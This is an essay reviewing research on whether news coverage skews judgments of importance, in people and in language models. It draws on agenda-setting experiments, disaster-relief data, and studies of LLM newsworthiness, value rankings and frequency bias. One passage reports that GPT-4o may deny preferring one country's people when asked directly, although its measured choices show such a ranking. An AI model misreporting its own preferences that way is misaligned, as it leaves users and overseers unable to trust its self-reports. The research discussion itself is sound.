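For *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*, Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982) paid residents of New Haven, Connecticut, to watch recordings of the previous evening's newscast on four days, supposedly to find out how the public evaluates news programmes. The researchers had secretly added old stories about one national problem and removed other stories to make room. In the first experiment, 13 people saw four stories about weaknesses in the US military,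 totalling 18 minutes, while 15 people saw no stories about defence. In the second, three groups of 14 or 15 people saw added stories about defence, pollution or inflation.

Participants rated each problem before the first broadcast and again a day after the last one, on a scale from 4 to 20. The researchers used the earlier rating to predict the later one and then measured how far the actual rating was above or below the prediction:

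| Problem | Viewers who saw added stories about it | Other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Defence, first experiment | +0.90 | −0.79 |
| Defence, second experiment | +0.76 | −0.44 and −0.34 |
| Pollution | +1.53 | −0.71 and −0.23 |
| Inflation | +0.11 | −0.11 and −0.06 |

The results for defence and pollution were statistically significant. In the first experiment, defence rose from sixth to second among eight problems for those who had seen the stories, though the two groups ended up only 1.7 points apart on the adjusted ratings. The rating for inflation hardly changed, probably because participants in the second experiment already gave it 18.5 points out of 20 on average.

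These experiments were small. The researchers also assigned whole sessions of five to ten people to a condition, and people in the same session sometimes chatted during the broadcast. Iyengar and Kinder later ran a longer series of experiments and again concluded, in *News That Matters*, that issues become more important to viewers when the national news covers them at length.

The availability heuristic does not seem to explain the effect. If it did, viewers who remembered more of the added stories should have rated the problem higher. Iyengar and colleagues instead found a slightly negative correlation in both experiments. Neither correlation was statistically significant, although samples this small could easily miss a weak link. Viewers who argued more with the stories, for example by objecting that a report was one-sided, changed their ratings less, and they tended to know more about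 politics. News coverage therefore may not affect judgments of importance in the same way as it affects estimates of frequency.

The added stories also contained arguments. One reported that Soviet conventional forces were superior to American ones, and another that military recruits were poorly educated. Even a single story like these gives someone a reason to worry more about defence. The experiments therefore show that news can change what people consider important, but not how much of the change comes from the amount of coverage and how much from its content.

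### Disaster relief during the Olympics

A severe earthquake is more likely than a mild one to make the news and to receive foreign aid, so coverage and aid would be correlated even if coverage had no effect on aid. In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, Eisensee and Strömberg (2007) avoided this problem by using the amount of other news at the time, which affects coverage but is unrelated to the disaster.

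One of their examples is a storm in India in May 1999 that reportedly killed 278 people. On the same day, a student shot six classmates at a school near Atlanta. US television networks covered the shooting but not the storm, and its victims received no US government relief. About a year earlier, when there was less other news, the networks covered a storm that killed 250 people in India. Two days later, the US ambassador declared that storm a disaster, which made relief available.

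To test this more generally, Eisensee and Strömberg used data on 5,212 natural disasters abroad from 1968 to 2002. The US government's Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance provided relief after 19% of them, and the networks' evening news covered about 10%. The researchers measured competing news by whether the Olympic Games took place just after the disaster, and by the average time the evening news spent on its top three items over the next 40 days. They also controlled for the country, the type of disaster, the month and the year.

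| Competing news | Chance of television coverage | Chance of US relief |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 more minutes on the top three items | 4 points lower | 3 points lower |
| Disaster during the Olympics | 5 points lower | 6 points lower |

A disaster during the Olympics would have to kill about three times as many people as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of relief.

If competing news affects relief only by pushing disasters off television, the effect of coverage itself follows from a division:

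effect of coverage on relief = effect of competing news on relief ÷ effect of competing news on coverage

Each extra minute on the top three items lowers the chance of relief by 1.19 percentage points and the chance of coverage by 1.63 points. Dividing the first by the second implies that being on television raises the chance of relief by about 73 points. The same calculation for the Olympics gives more than 100 points, which is impossible, so these estimates are imprecise. When the researchers combined both measures and allowed for the number of people killed and affected, they got 68 points with a standard error of 25, which is still compatible with an effect of only about 20 points.

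This large effect applies only to disasters that television covers when little else is happening and ignores otherwise. The 2004 Indian Ocean earthquake was certain to receive relief with or without coverage, and many small disasters were certain to receive none. Across all disasters, Eisensee and Strömberg think the average effect is unlikely to exceed 16 points.

The causal reading is convincing mainly because the Olympics do not affect how deadly a storm is. In the data, neither measure of competing news was related to the number of people killed or affected. The weak point is the assumption that competing news affects relief only through coverage, since a busy week might also distract the officials who decide on relief. To check this, the researchers left out the four Summer Games that had caused political controversy, and found an equally strong link between the Olympics and relief.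 They also left out the busiest third of each year's news, when a crisis might have occupied the government, and got a similar but much less precise estimate of the effect of coverage.

However, the outcome in this study is a government decision to send relief, which is not quite a judgment of importance. An ambassador can respond to television coverage of a storm without believing that it was worse than a storm that got no coverage. Officials may have acted because voters lobbied them, because relief brings good publicity, or because they took coverage as a sign of what Americans cared about. Coverage may also have made people consider the disaster more important, which would be agenda-setting. Eisensee and Strömberg can't tell which of these happened.

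### Which missing person deserves coverage

US news media give far more attention to missing white women and girls, particularly those who are young, attractive and middle class, than to other missing people. The journalist Gwen Ifill called this "missing white woman syndrome". If language models simply reproduced the priorities of the news in their training text, they should show the same bias.

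*Exploring the News Judgment of Large Language Models* (Long, McCray and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models: GPT-4o, o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.1, Mistral Large and DeepSeek Chat V3. Each model was asked to act as an experienced assignment editor at a newspaper in Charlotte, Minneapolis or Phoenix and to pick, from 20 fictional missing-persons cases, a fixed number (such as two or five) that most deserved in-depth reporting.

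The researchers wrote 40 basic cases and assigned race and gender at random in many separate trials, so a model's preference for one group could not come from that group having more alarming cases. In some trials they stated the person's race, in others they used only a name that Americans associate with a particular group, and in others they did both.

With labels, seven of the eight models chose Black people more often than white people. GPT-4o chose Black people about twice as often, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking chose both about equally. When the lists also included Latino and Asian people, the models usually picked Black people most often, then Latino, white and Asian people. With names alone, most of the difference between groups disappeared, although GPT-4o and Mistral Large still chose people with names associated with Black Americans somewhat more often. The preference returned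 when the researchers gave both the name and the label.

Most of the models had the opposite racial bias to the one known from newsrooms, but their gender bias was in the same direction. About 60% of the people they chose were female, although the lists were balanced. Long and colleagues point out that this preference may be reasonable, because missing women may be in greater danger.

The models differed more on other details:

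- Children made up about 75% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's choices but only about 25% of o3-mini's.
- Claude also chose older people in about 15% of cases, while GPT-4o almost never chose them.
- Hints that another person was involved, a common feature of famous cases, made little difference to any of the models.

Long and colleagues suggest that post-training may have overcorrected for historical bias, which would fit the much stronger effect of explicit labels. But they tested only finished models, so they could not tell whether the preference existed before post-training. They also suggest that training text may reflect recent public attention to racial disparities. Models are trained on both the lopsided coverage of missing people and the articles that criticise it, and the critical articles usually state the race of the people concerned. The preference for Black people could therefore also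 come from news coverage, through what the articles say about race rather than how many there are about each group.

Whose judgment the models' choices represent is also unclear. A model playing an editor might predict which cases a typical editor would choose, or it might decide which ones an editor ought to choose. Given how newsrooms have behaved, the preference for Black people looks like a mistake if the model was predicting, but otherwise it could be a deliberate choice to favour people whom other newspapers neglect. No human editors judged the same 20 cases, so the models' choices can be compared only with the general pattern in the news.

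### The value of a life or an hour

Other studies come closer to a model's own judgment because they don't ask it to play anybody. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), researchers calculated exchange rates between lives in different countries from models' preferences between outcomes. They assumed that the value a model places on N lives in country X has the form

U(N) = a · ln(N) + b

where a and b are numbers fitted for each country. The exchange rate is the number of lives in one country that gives the same value as a certain number in another. Suppose, with invented figures, that a is 1 for both countries and b is 0.7 higher for the second. One life in the second country is then worth e^0.7, or about two lives, in the first.

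GPT-4o valued lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. If more coverage led the model to value lives more, the order should be the reverse, because English-language text almost certainly contains more about each death in the United States than about each death in Pakistan. But the researchers did not compare the exchange rates between lives with the amount of coverage, and coverage could still have some effect that post-training outweighs.

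The rates may also depend on the situation. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that models' preferences among countries change with the deployment context, which makes it harder to treat one ranking of lives as the model's own.

*A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026) examined how much compensation five models assign to people in different countries for waiting. The researchers predicted an amount for each country from its GDP, adjusted for local prices, then counted the countries for which the models gave more. On average, the models did so for 64.5% of the countries in Oceania, and for all five models the share was lower in Asia and South America. The researchers don't treat GDP or any other indicator as the right answer. They compared the amounts with economic indicators rather than news coverage, and Oceania is not obviously the region with the most coverage.

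*The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) measures the number of English-language news articles from 2020 to 2026 per recorded conflict event in 22 conflict zones. This reporting rate ranged from 0.29 in Myanmar to 63.9 in Israel, a 224-fold difference. The paper also investigates whether such gaps affect how models reason about conflicts and forecast them. This tests models' knowledge rather than their judgments of importance, because a model can be bad at predicting events in Myanmar and still consider the war there as important as any other.

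None of these studies isolates the effect of coverage on a model's judgments. Countries with more coverage also differ in wealth, language and politics, any of which may affect the model's answers. Researchers could address this using the daily measure of competing news that Eisensee and Strömberg published. They could describe similar disasters to a model, some from Olympic weeks and some from quiet ones, and ask which deserved more help. If the model chose those from quiet weeks more often, coverage would be a likely reason, although those disasters were also more likely to receive US relief, which people may have written about.

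### Predicting editors and the public

Most research on newsworthiness measures how well a model agrees with journalists. The clearest case is *NewsHomepages* (2025), which trained models on the homepages of news outlets, where editors give the most prominent places to the stories they consider most important. It then used the models to rank policies of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors by newsworthiness. When journalists saw summaries of the top ten policies, 81% said they were impressed and would consider using such a system. Because such a model predicts editors' choices, it should reproduce their priorities, including any excessive interest in crime. Its rankings would give a distorted picture if someone used them to decide which problems do the most harm.

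Hagar, Silver and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Assisted News Discovery in High-Volume Information Streams*, gave models explicit criteria: timeliness, impact, controversy and whether a story matters beyond its own field. At best, the models' ratings were within one point of the experts' in 92% of cases. This measure is lenient, since always answering 3 on a five-point scale would be within one point of every rating from 2 to 4. The models did worse on finer judgments that require a reporter's knowledge of a subject. Because the criteria were in the prompt, the ratings show how well a model applies journalists' standards but reveal little about what it would consider important without them.

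Disagreement among editors also limits how closely a model can match their judgments. In *Public Service Algorithm* (2025), 30 experienced editors rated news articles on editorial values and interpreted concepts such as "diversity" and "forward looking" differently. The study used only 30 articles, and the editors completed 68.9% of the ratings.

For *Going with the Mainstream* (2026), Kang, Vos and colleagues had GPT-4o answer a survey for journalists about their role, their ethics and how they establish facts. When it answered as a journalist, its answers were closest to those of politically centrist, full-time journalists whose employers have a background in television. However, the survey did not ask it to rank stories or public problems. The paper also cites a 2023 test by Nicholas Diakopoulos, in which ChatGPT's ratings of the newsworthiness of scientific abstracts correlated highly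 with experts' ratings.

A model can also predict what voters think matters, which often differs from what editors think matters. Researchers who use models as substitutes for survey respondents have had limited success. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) reports that models do not closely reproduce the results of US opinion polls on political issues, and that their answers can vary less than people's.

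Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, compared simulated respondents with real participants in the European Social Survey. Given a country's name, the model applied a general assumption to everyone who lived there, and it recovered almost nothing about how individuals within a country differ. A regional average calculated from survey data alone was closer to the true national averages than the model's estimates were. A model's answer about what people in a country worry about most may therefore come from a general assumption about that country, and news coverage is only one possible source of that assumption.

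## Does the bias extend from frequency to importance?

The case for thinking that language models overrate problems with a lot of coverage rests on four claims:

1. How much people write about something depends on how surprising and interesting it is, as well as on how many people it affects.
2. Language models learn how much people write about each thing.
3. When the stakes are equal, models judge the thing with more coverage to be more important.
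4. The amount of coverage is a poor guide to importance.

The third and fourth claims are enough for the conclusion, because a model that relies on a poor guide to importance will judge it badly, whatever led it to use that guide. The first two explain how ordinary training text could have this effect. The evidence is good for the first claim and fair for the second. Researchers have hardly tested the third, and whether the fourth is true depends on what "importance" means.

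### Coverage and the number of people affected

News coverage follows importance to some extent. Of the 22 countries in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, Ukraine had the most recorded conflict events (266,664) and the most English-language articles (1.1 million). *How Loud Rumbles Hit Newsstands* (2026) compared landslide reports in German news with two outside sources on where landslides happen. Depending on the source, 53% or 66% of countries in the Global North got about the expected share of reports, as did 85% or 66% of countries in the Global South. The number of reports might therefore mostly reflect events, with surprise and interest adding only some noise.

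Noise would not favour one group of countries, but German news over-reported landslides in 44% or 31% of northern countries, compared with 3% or 13% of southern ones. *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events* (2025) also cites Eisensee and Strömberg's estimate that a disaster in Africa has to kill 40 times as many people as one in Eastern Europe to get the same coverage in US media.

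It is harder to be sure that a researcher has counted the right stakes. Poland has one of the highest numbers of articles per conflict event, although there is almost no fighting there. According to *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, this coverage was about refugees from the war in Ukraine. The articles reported something that affected many people, but the conflict database doesn't count refugees. Comparisons between equally deadly causes, such as fires and drownings in the 1970s, avoid most of this problem and also show unequal coverage.

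### What models know about coverage

A model's internal numbers contain some information about how often a term appeared in its training text. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) reports that estimates from these numbers were within a factor of ten of the true count about 70% of the time. The method did not work for counts of two terms appearing together. This matters here because the coverage of a danger is closer to a count of pairs, such as "cable car" and "killed", than to a count of single terms.

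Models also lean towards famous names when they answer questions. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) included multiple-choice questions for which "none of the above" was correct. Models chose that answer 11% of the time and the most popular name 34% of the time.

Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten models to compare things by size, such as two rivers by length or two stadiums by capacity. Famous things are often bigger, so a model that picks the more famous one will often be right. To separate fame from size, the researchers selected questions so that the more famous thing was larger in exactly half of them. Models were about 1.1 to 1.25 times as likely to be right when fame pointed to the correct answer, which would raise an accuracy of 60% to between 66% and 75%. The researchers measured fame by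 page views, which are only a stand-in for how often a name appears in training text.

One could object that training text contains much more than news. It includes burden-of-disease tables, which add up the years of healthy life lost to each illness, and long arguments about what people owe to strangers. To predict such text well, a model has to learn the rankings and reasons in it. Very large models learned the typical colours of objects that writers seldom describe directly, so they may well also learn that heart disease is a bigger problem than its coverage suggests.

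Lehmann and colleagues' results partly support this objection. Their larger models relied more on the figures they had learned when those figures were accurate, while the smaller ones followed surface cues even when they had learned the right figures. Step-by-step reasoning made models of every size rely more on the figures.

However, the second claim is only that models learn the amount of coverage, and a model can learn both this and the disease tables. The question is which of the two affects its answer when a user asks about importance. The tables also rank diseases only against each other. Hardly anybody has published a ranking of a flood against a corrupt court or a dangerous toy, so a model has to work out such comparisons from something else.

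### Whether coverage changes judgments of importance

The most direct evidence for the third claim comes from repetition within a conversation. Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, told four models to act as social media users and showed them five feeds of four posts each. One post appeared in all five feeds. Each model then rated the repeated statement and three new ones on a scale from 1 to 7. Some of the models rated repeated statements as more important than new ones:

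| Model | Change in importance | Change in truth |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | +1.18 | +1.01 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | +0.61 | +0.98 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | −0.15 | +0.10 |

These models are all small, and even the direction of the effect differs among them. Bouleimen and colleagues also cite a 2023 study in which repetition raised an older OpenAI model's ratings of truth but not of importance.

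The effect was weaker for statements that a model already considered important. The researchers described it with the equation

r′ = r + offset + (r − 4) × tilt

where r is the average rating of a statement when it is new and r′ is its average rating after repetition. For Gemma's importance ratings, in one of the two settings, the offset was 0.88 and the tilt was −0.55. Repetition therefore added 0.88 points to a statement that Gemma would otherwise rate 4, but only 0.33 to one it would rate 5. Disasters that kill many people probably start near the top of the scale, where repetition would add little or nothing.

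The experiment compares seeing a statement five times with never seeing it, so it can't show whether five exposures have more effect than one. The models could also comment on or reshare posts in the feeds. A model that had just shared a statement several times might call that statement important because that is consistent with its earlier behaviour. Repetition in a prompt may also affect a model quite differently from repetition in training text.

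Reward models, which developers train to score answers as people would, may show a similar effect. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every word and word fragment in their vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models overvalued frequent words. Using such scores in post-training could pass on a preference for the familiar to language models. This evidence is indirect, because the study measured the frequency of words rather than the coverage of events, and the prompt asked for the "greatest" thing rather than the most important.

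GPT-4o ranks lives in Pakistan above lives in the United States, which seems to contradict the third claim. However, *Utility Engineering* reports that the model may deny preferring one country's people when asked directly, so whether researchers find a preference at all depends on how they ask. The ranking is also consistent with coverage having an effect that other influences outweigh.

Models can also take into account how many people would live or die when a question states the numbers. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gave models dilemmas in which an action would save some people and kill others. In written dilemmas, the 90-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 chose to act with a probability of about 0.1 when the action would save one person for every ten it killed, and about 0.6 when it would save ten for every one it killed. Most of the other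 models showed a similar pattern. When the researchers presented the dilemmas as images, the numbers often had little effect on the models' choices. The people in these dilemmas had neutral characteristics, so the test doesn't show what happens when one group gets far more coverage than the other. People who ask which world problems deserve attention also seldom include the death tolls.

### The influence of post-training

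Post-training may affect a model's judgments of importance more than how often things are mentioned in its pretraining text. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that fine-tuning on example answers largely sets the values a model expresses. Further training on pairs of better and worse answers usually changed those values little, because the two answers in widely used data sets express nearly the same values. When the researchers used pairs that differed strongly in values, this later training could also override the earlier values. A developer could therefore try to train a model to count every life equally, whatever its pretraining text contains.

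Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested how closely a model's opinions follow the mix of opinions in this kind of training. They chose survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different answers. They then built eleven training sets in which one group's answers made up 0%, 10% and so on up to 100% of the examples. After training, they calculated

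agreement = answers that match group 1 ÷ (answers that match group 1 + answers that match group 2)

In an invented example where 70% of the training examples match group 1 and the agreement is 0.85, the model has amplified the majority by 0.15. All five training methods that Liu and colleagues tried amplified the majority on questions covered in training. When the models reasoned before answering, their agreement came close to the actual share.

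Answers to questions that the training did not cover moved in the same direction, but by less. This partly addresses the objection about post-training. Developers are likely to write examples about well-known controversies. Those examples would have less influence on answers about an obscure hazard, so the pretraining text could still affect them.

Liu and colleagues also show that evaluative answers can depend on proportions in the training text. But they varied how many examples supported each opinion, whereas the third claim is about the number of reports. These can differ because a factual report of a flood need not include a statement that the flood is important.

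A model's rankings may also have no effect outside the test. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models choose between outcomes, such as saving numbers of lives in different countries. The choices were coherent enough that a fitted ranking predicted 94% of held-out choices. The researchers then told each model that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its essay, grant summary, incident report or translation won a competition. Judges preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome only 51% of the time, which is about chance. When the researchers simply urged the models to do well, judges preferred the result 77% of the time.

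So a model that ranks one country's lives above another's does not seem to work harder for the people it ranks higher. But when people ask a chatbot what matters, the ranking may itself be the answer they get. Zhou and Ackerman cite another 2026 study, by Slama and colleagues, in which models' donation advice matched their measured preferences.

### Standards of importance

A judgment of importance can be wrong only by some standard, and people use several:

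| Standard | What it compares | An objection to using it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Lives lost | How many people die | It counts a death at 9 and a death at 90 the same, and ignores injuries |
| Severity | How much each victim loses, for example in years of healthy life | One terrible case would outrank a moderate harm to millions |
| Injustice or intent | Whether somebody wronged the victims | A person who dies of a disease loses as much as a murder victim |
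| Preventability | How much harm a given effort would prevent | People who are expensive to help would come last |

These standards rank heart disease and homicide differently. Heart disease kills far more people, but murder victims tend to be younger, so each loses more years of life, and someone has wronged them. Preventability depends on how much another million dollars would do to prevent each, which death totals don't measure.

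Aid agencies face the same conflict when they allocate funds. *AllotNet* (2026), a paper on software for distributing humanitarian aid, cites a United Nations overview in which 239 million people are in need in 2026, but the most urgent plan includes only 87 million. Choosing whom to include requires a standard. *AllotNet* warns that strict cost-effectiveness can imply that the most vulnerable people are not worth helping, but also that people who decide without such calculations may favour their own group.

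People hold some standards that many would reject on reflection, such as giving less to those who seem to have caused their own need. *FairFund-Bench* (2026), a test of how models divide money among people asking for help, gives models credit for agreeing with this tendency. The paper nevertheless says the tendency is not a principled theory of justice and expresses strong concern about models that copy it.

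Coverage could be a reasonable guide to importance if intent is given a lot of weight. In the *New York Times* figures for 2023, homicide got about 430 times as many articles per death as heart disease. This coverage would be proportionate if a murder mattered 430 times as much as a death from heart disease. A death from terrorism would have to matter about 190,000 times as much.

Coverage also depends on things that don't affect importance under any of the four standards. Whether the Olympics are on affects how much coverage a disaster gets, but not how many people the disaster kills, how badly it hurts them, whether someone is to blame or whether help would save them. Newspapers also report what has changed. If a disease kills the same number of people every week, a newspaper can leave it out because readers already know about it, even if nobody at the newspaper thinks the disease is unimportant.

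### Coverage as evidence of what people value

Gordon and Van Durme's second hypothesis, that people write more about what they value even when it is unsurprising, is the hardest objection to the fourth claim. If it is right, the gap between how often something happens and how often people write about it may show how much they value it. A corpus that mentioned every event exactly as often as it happens would consist almost entirely of breaths, blinks and thoughts, and would give a model trained on it little evidence that a murder matters more than a blink. Writers who report the murder and skip the blinks have already made some judgments about importance, and a developer who corrected the text to match world frequencies would discard them.

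This objection is right about what text contains, but it needs two qualifications. First, people also write about things that interest them but aren't important to them, and the number of articles on a topic doesn't show which motive led people to write. Gordon and Van Durme say that some topics interest people however common they are, and they include celebrity scandals among their examples of what newspapers over-report. Few readers of an article about an actor's divorce would say that the divorce mattered more than a factory fire they had never heard of.

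The other qualification is that text records the values of the people who write and read it. A report on a forest fire that leaves out the deer shows what readers value, but not what the fire did to the deer. Poor people, people in distant countries and people who can't write are at a similar disadvantage, since others decide whether their losses are worth an article. In a corpus of mostly English text, the values of English-speaking writers are heavily overrepresented.

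*Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) gives some evidence that this gap affects the models. Their predictions of people's life satisfaction were least accurate in countries underrepresented online. These errors reflect a lack of knowledge, but a model that is wrong about how people live is also less likely to estimate accurately how much a loss would hurt them.

*The Limits of LLM Forecasting* found another such failure. Llama 3.3 predicted that violence would escalate in all 210 test cases from the seven countries with the least coverage per conflict event, but it escalated in only 53. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in all 120 cases from the four countries with the most coverage, where violence escalated in five. Part of the difference is justified, because escalation was about six times as common in the first group. But a model that predicts escalation in Myanmar every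 month doesn't help a user identify the months when violence will escalate.

One defence of coverage is that text also includes appeals by aid organisations and reports by local journalists, written because others overlook these people. Death counts are also affected by uneven coverage, since the conflict database behind these figures relies partly on news reports and misses more events in countries with less media access. A model that ranked conflicts only by recorded events would therefore still underrate the places that journalists can't reach.

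Coverage is therefore some evidence of what writers and their readers care about. It is a good guide to importance only for someone who thinks that what these people care about should determine what counts as important, and only after excluding what they find merely entertaining.

### Two invented hazards

An invented example shows what ratings one would expect if a model follows deaths, coverage or both. Fumes from faulty stoves kill 10,000 people a year and get 100 articles. Cable-car crashes kill 100 people a year and get 10,000 articles. Suppose a model rates importance on a scale from 0 to 10 according to

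rating = a × log₁₀(deaths) + b × log₁₀(articles)

where a and b are the weights it gives to deaths and coverage.

| What the model follows | a | b | Stove fumes | Cable-car crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 2 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Coverage | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Both equally | 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 |

Two ratings of 6 would be hard to interpret. They could come from a model that bases its ratings on both deaths and coverage, or from one that gives every hazard a 6. They could also come from a model that bases its ratings only on deaths and wrongly estimates that each hazard kills 1,000 people. In that case, coverage may have distorted the estimate of deaths, but the importance ratings would be sound given that estimate.

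Two additions would help distinguish between these explanations. One is a third hazard that kills 10,000 people and gets 10,000 articles. A model whose ratings depend on both deaths and coverage would rate it 8, while a model that always answers 6 would still rate it 6. The other is to ask the model how many people each hazard kills.

A model may give two hazards similar ratings even if its ratings depend on how many people each hazard kills. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) had models rate how good or bad it would feel to win or lose sums of money up to £12. In nine post-trained models, the ratings were roughly proportional to the amount raised to a power between 0.01 and 0.37. If ratings of deaths scaled the same way, a hazard with 100 times as many deaths would get a rating only 1.05 to 5.5 times as high. Deaths may not scale like small sums of money, but a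 narrow gap between two ratings is only weak evidence that the death toll doesn't affect a model's ratings.

The example also works only if deaths are all that matter. If the cable-car company had ignored safety warnings for years, some people would argue that the injustice justifies a high rating for the crashes. A fair test needs hazards that are alike in deaths, severity, blame and preventability.

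### An experiment that could settle the third claim

Researchers could test the effect of coverage by controlling it during training:

1. Invent several events, such as floods in fictional towns, with the same death toll and similar causes, victims and chances of prevention.
2. Write articles that repeat the basic facts about each event in different words, without adding arguments or new details.
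3. Train several copies of one model on text that differs only in how many articles cover each event, for example 50 or 5,000. Each flood should get heavy coverage in some copies and light coverage in others, and unrelated text should fill the remaining space.
4. Ask every copy how many people died in each flood and how important it was.
5. Ask about importance again with the death toll in the question, and once more with a stated standard such as lives lost.
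6. Give the copies the same post-training and repeat the questions.

The combination of answers would show where a bias comes from:

| Effect of more articles on estimated deaths | Effect on importance | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Coverage doesn't distort either answer |
| Higher | None | The bias affects only frequency |
| Higher | Higher, but not when the question gives the toll | The model overrates the flood because it overestimates the deaths |
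| None | Higher | Coverage affects importance directly |

The lightly covered floods would need enough articles for every copy of the model to recall the death toll. Otherwise, a low rating might mean only that the model didn't properly learn about the flood. The articles about each flood should also make clear that they describe the same event, or a model might add up their death tolls.

If coverage affects a model's answer to the open question, the answer is not necessarily wrong. A visitor who saw the same flood on every front page could reasonably infer that the people there considered it important, and a model's answer might reflect the same inference. But if the question gives both death tolls and asks for a comparison by lives lost alone, a preference for the better-covered flood would be an error.

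The experiment could also include a version in which the extra articles tell the stories of individual victims. Comparing this version with plain repetition would separate the effect of the amount of coverage from the effect of its content, which the experiments with edited newscasts could not do.

Training a large model from scratch many times would be very expensive. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheaper procedure. Researchers choose test questions and edit the training documents that seem relevant to them. They then take a version of the model saved just before it read those documents and repeat that part of the training with the edited text. Nadkarni and colleagues used this procedure to study factual knowledge and gender bias, and found that current methods of identifying relevant documents don't fully explain what a model learns. Invented floods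 would reduce this problem, because the researchers would have written every document about them.

In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on size instead of importance. They trained small models of 163 million parameters on ordinary text plus some sentences that correctly compared two countries. They then asked the models questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil has about 15 times the area of France, but France appears about three times as often in the large corpus they took the ordinary text from.

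At many points during training, the researchers checked what best predicted the models' answers. Early on, the best predictor was how often each country had appeared in the training text so far. Later, the models tended to choose the country that came first in the question, or the one that came last. If the training text contained enough correct comparisons, they eventually learned to answer by area.

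To test whether mention counts caused the early habit, Chan and colleagues selected passages so that every country appeared about equally often. The habit became much weaker, and it nearly disappeared when they balanced the example comparisons too. This is good causal evidence that the amount of text about something can affect a model's judgment of it. But the selection also changed the text's topics, because it removed passages about American politics and added passages about places such as Madagascar. Articles about invented floods could avoid this change in topics.

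The researchers found the same early pattern in OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters, trained only on ordinary text. In the earliest saved version of the largest model, mention counts were the best predictor of its answers in 15 of 18 tasks. These included eight of the nine tasks in which the model had to pick the smaller of two values, where choosing the more famous item is usually wrong. By the end of this training, the two largest models had learned to compare countries by area, but the two smallest had not.

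Importance might turn out differently, because text often states a country's area but seldom states which of two floods matters more. Without such statements to correct it, a model might keep relying on mention counts. It might instead choose by the order of the options in the question, as Chan and colleagues' small models did with countries for lack of correct comparisons. Researchers who ask a model which of two floods is more important would therefore have to ask in both orders and test the model at several stages of training.
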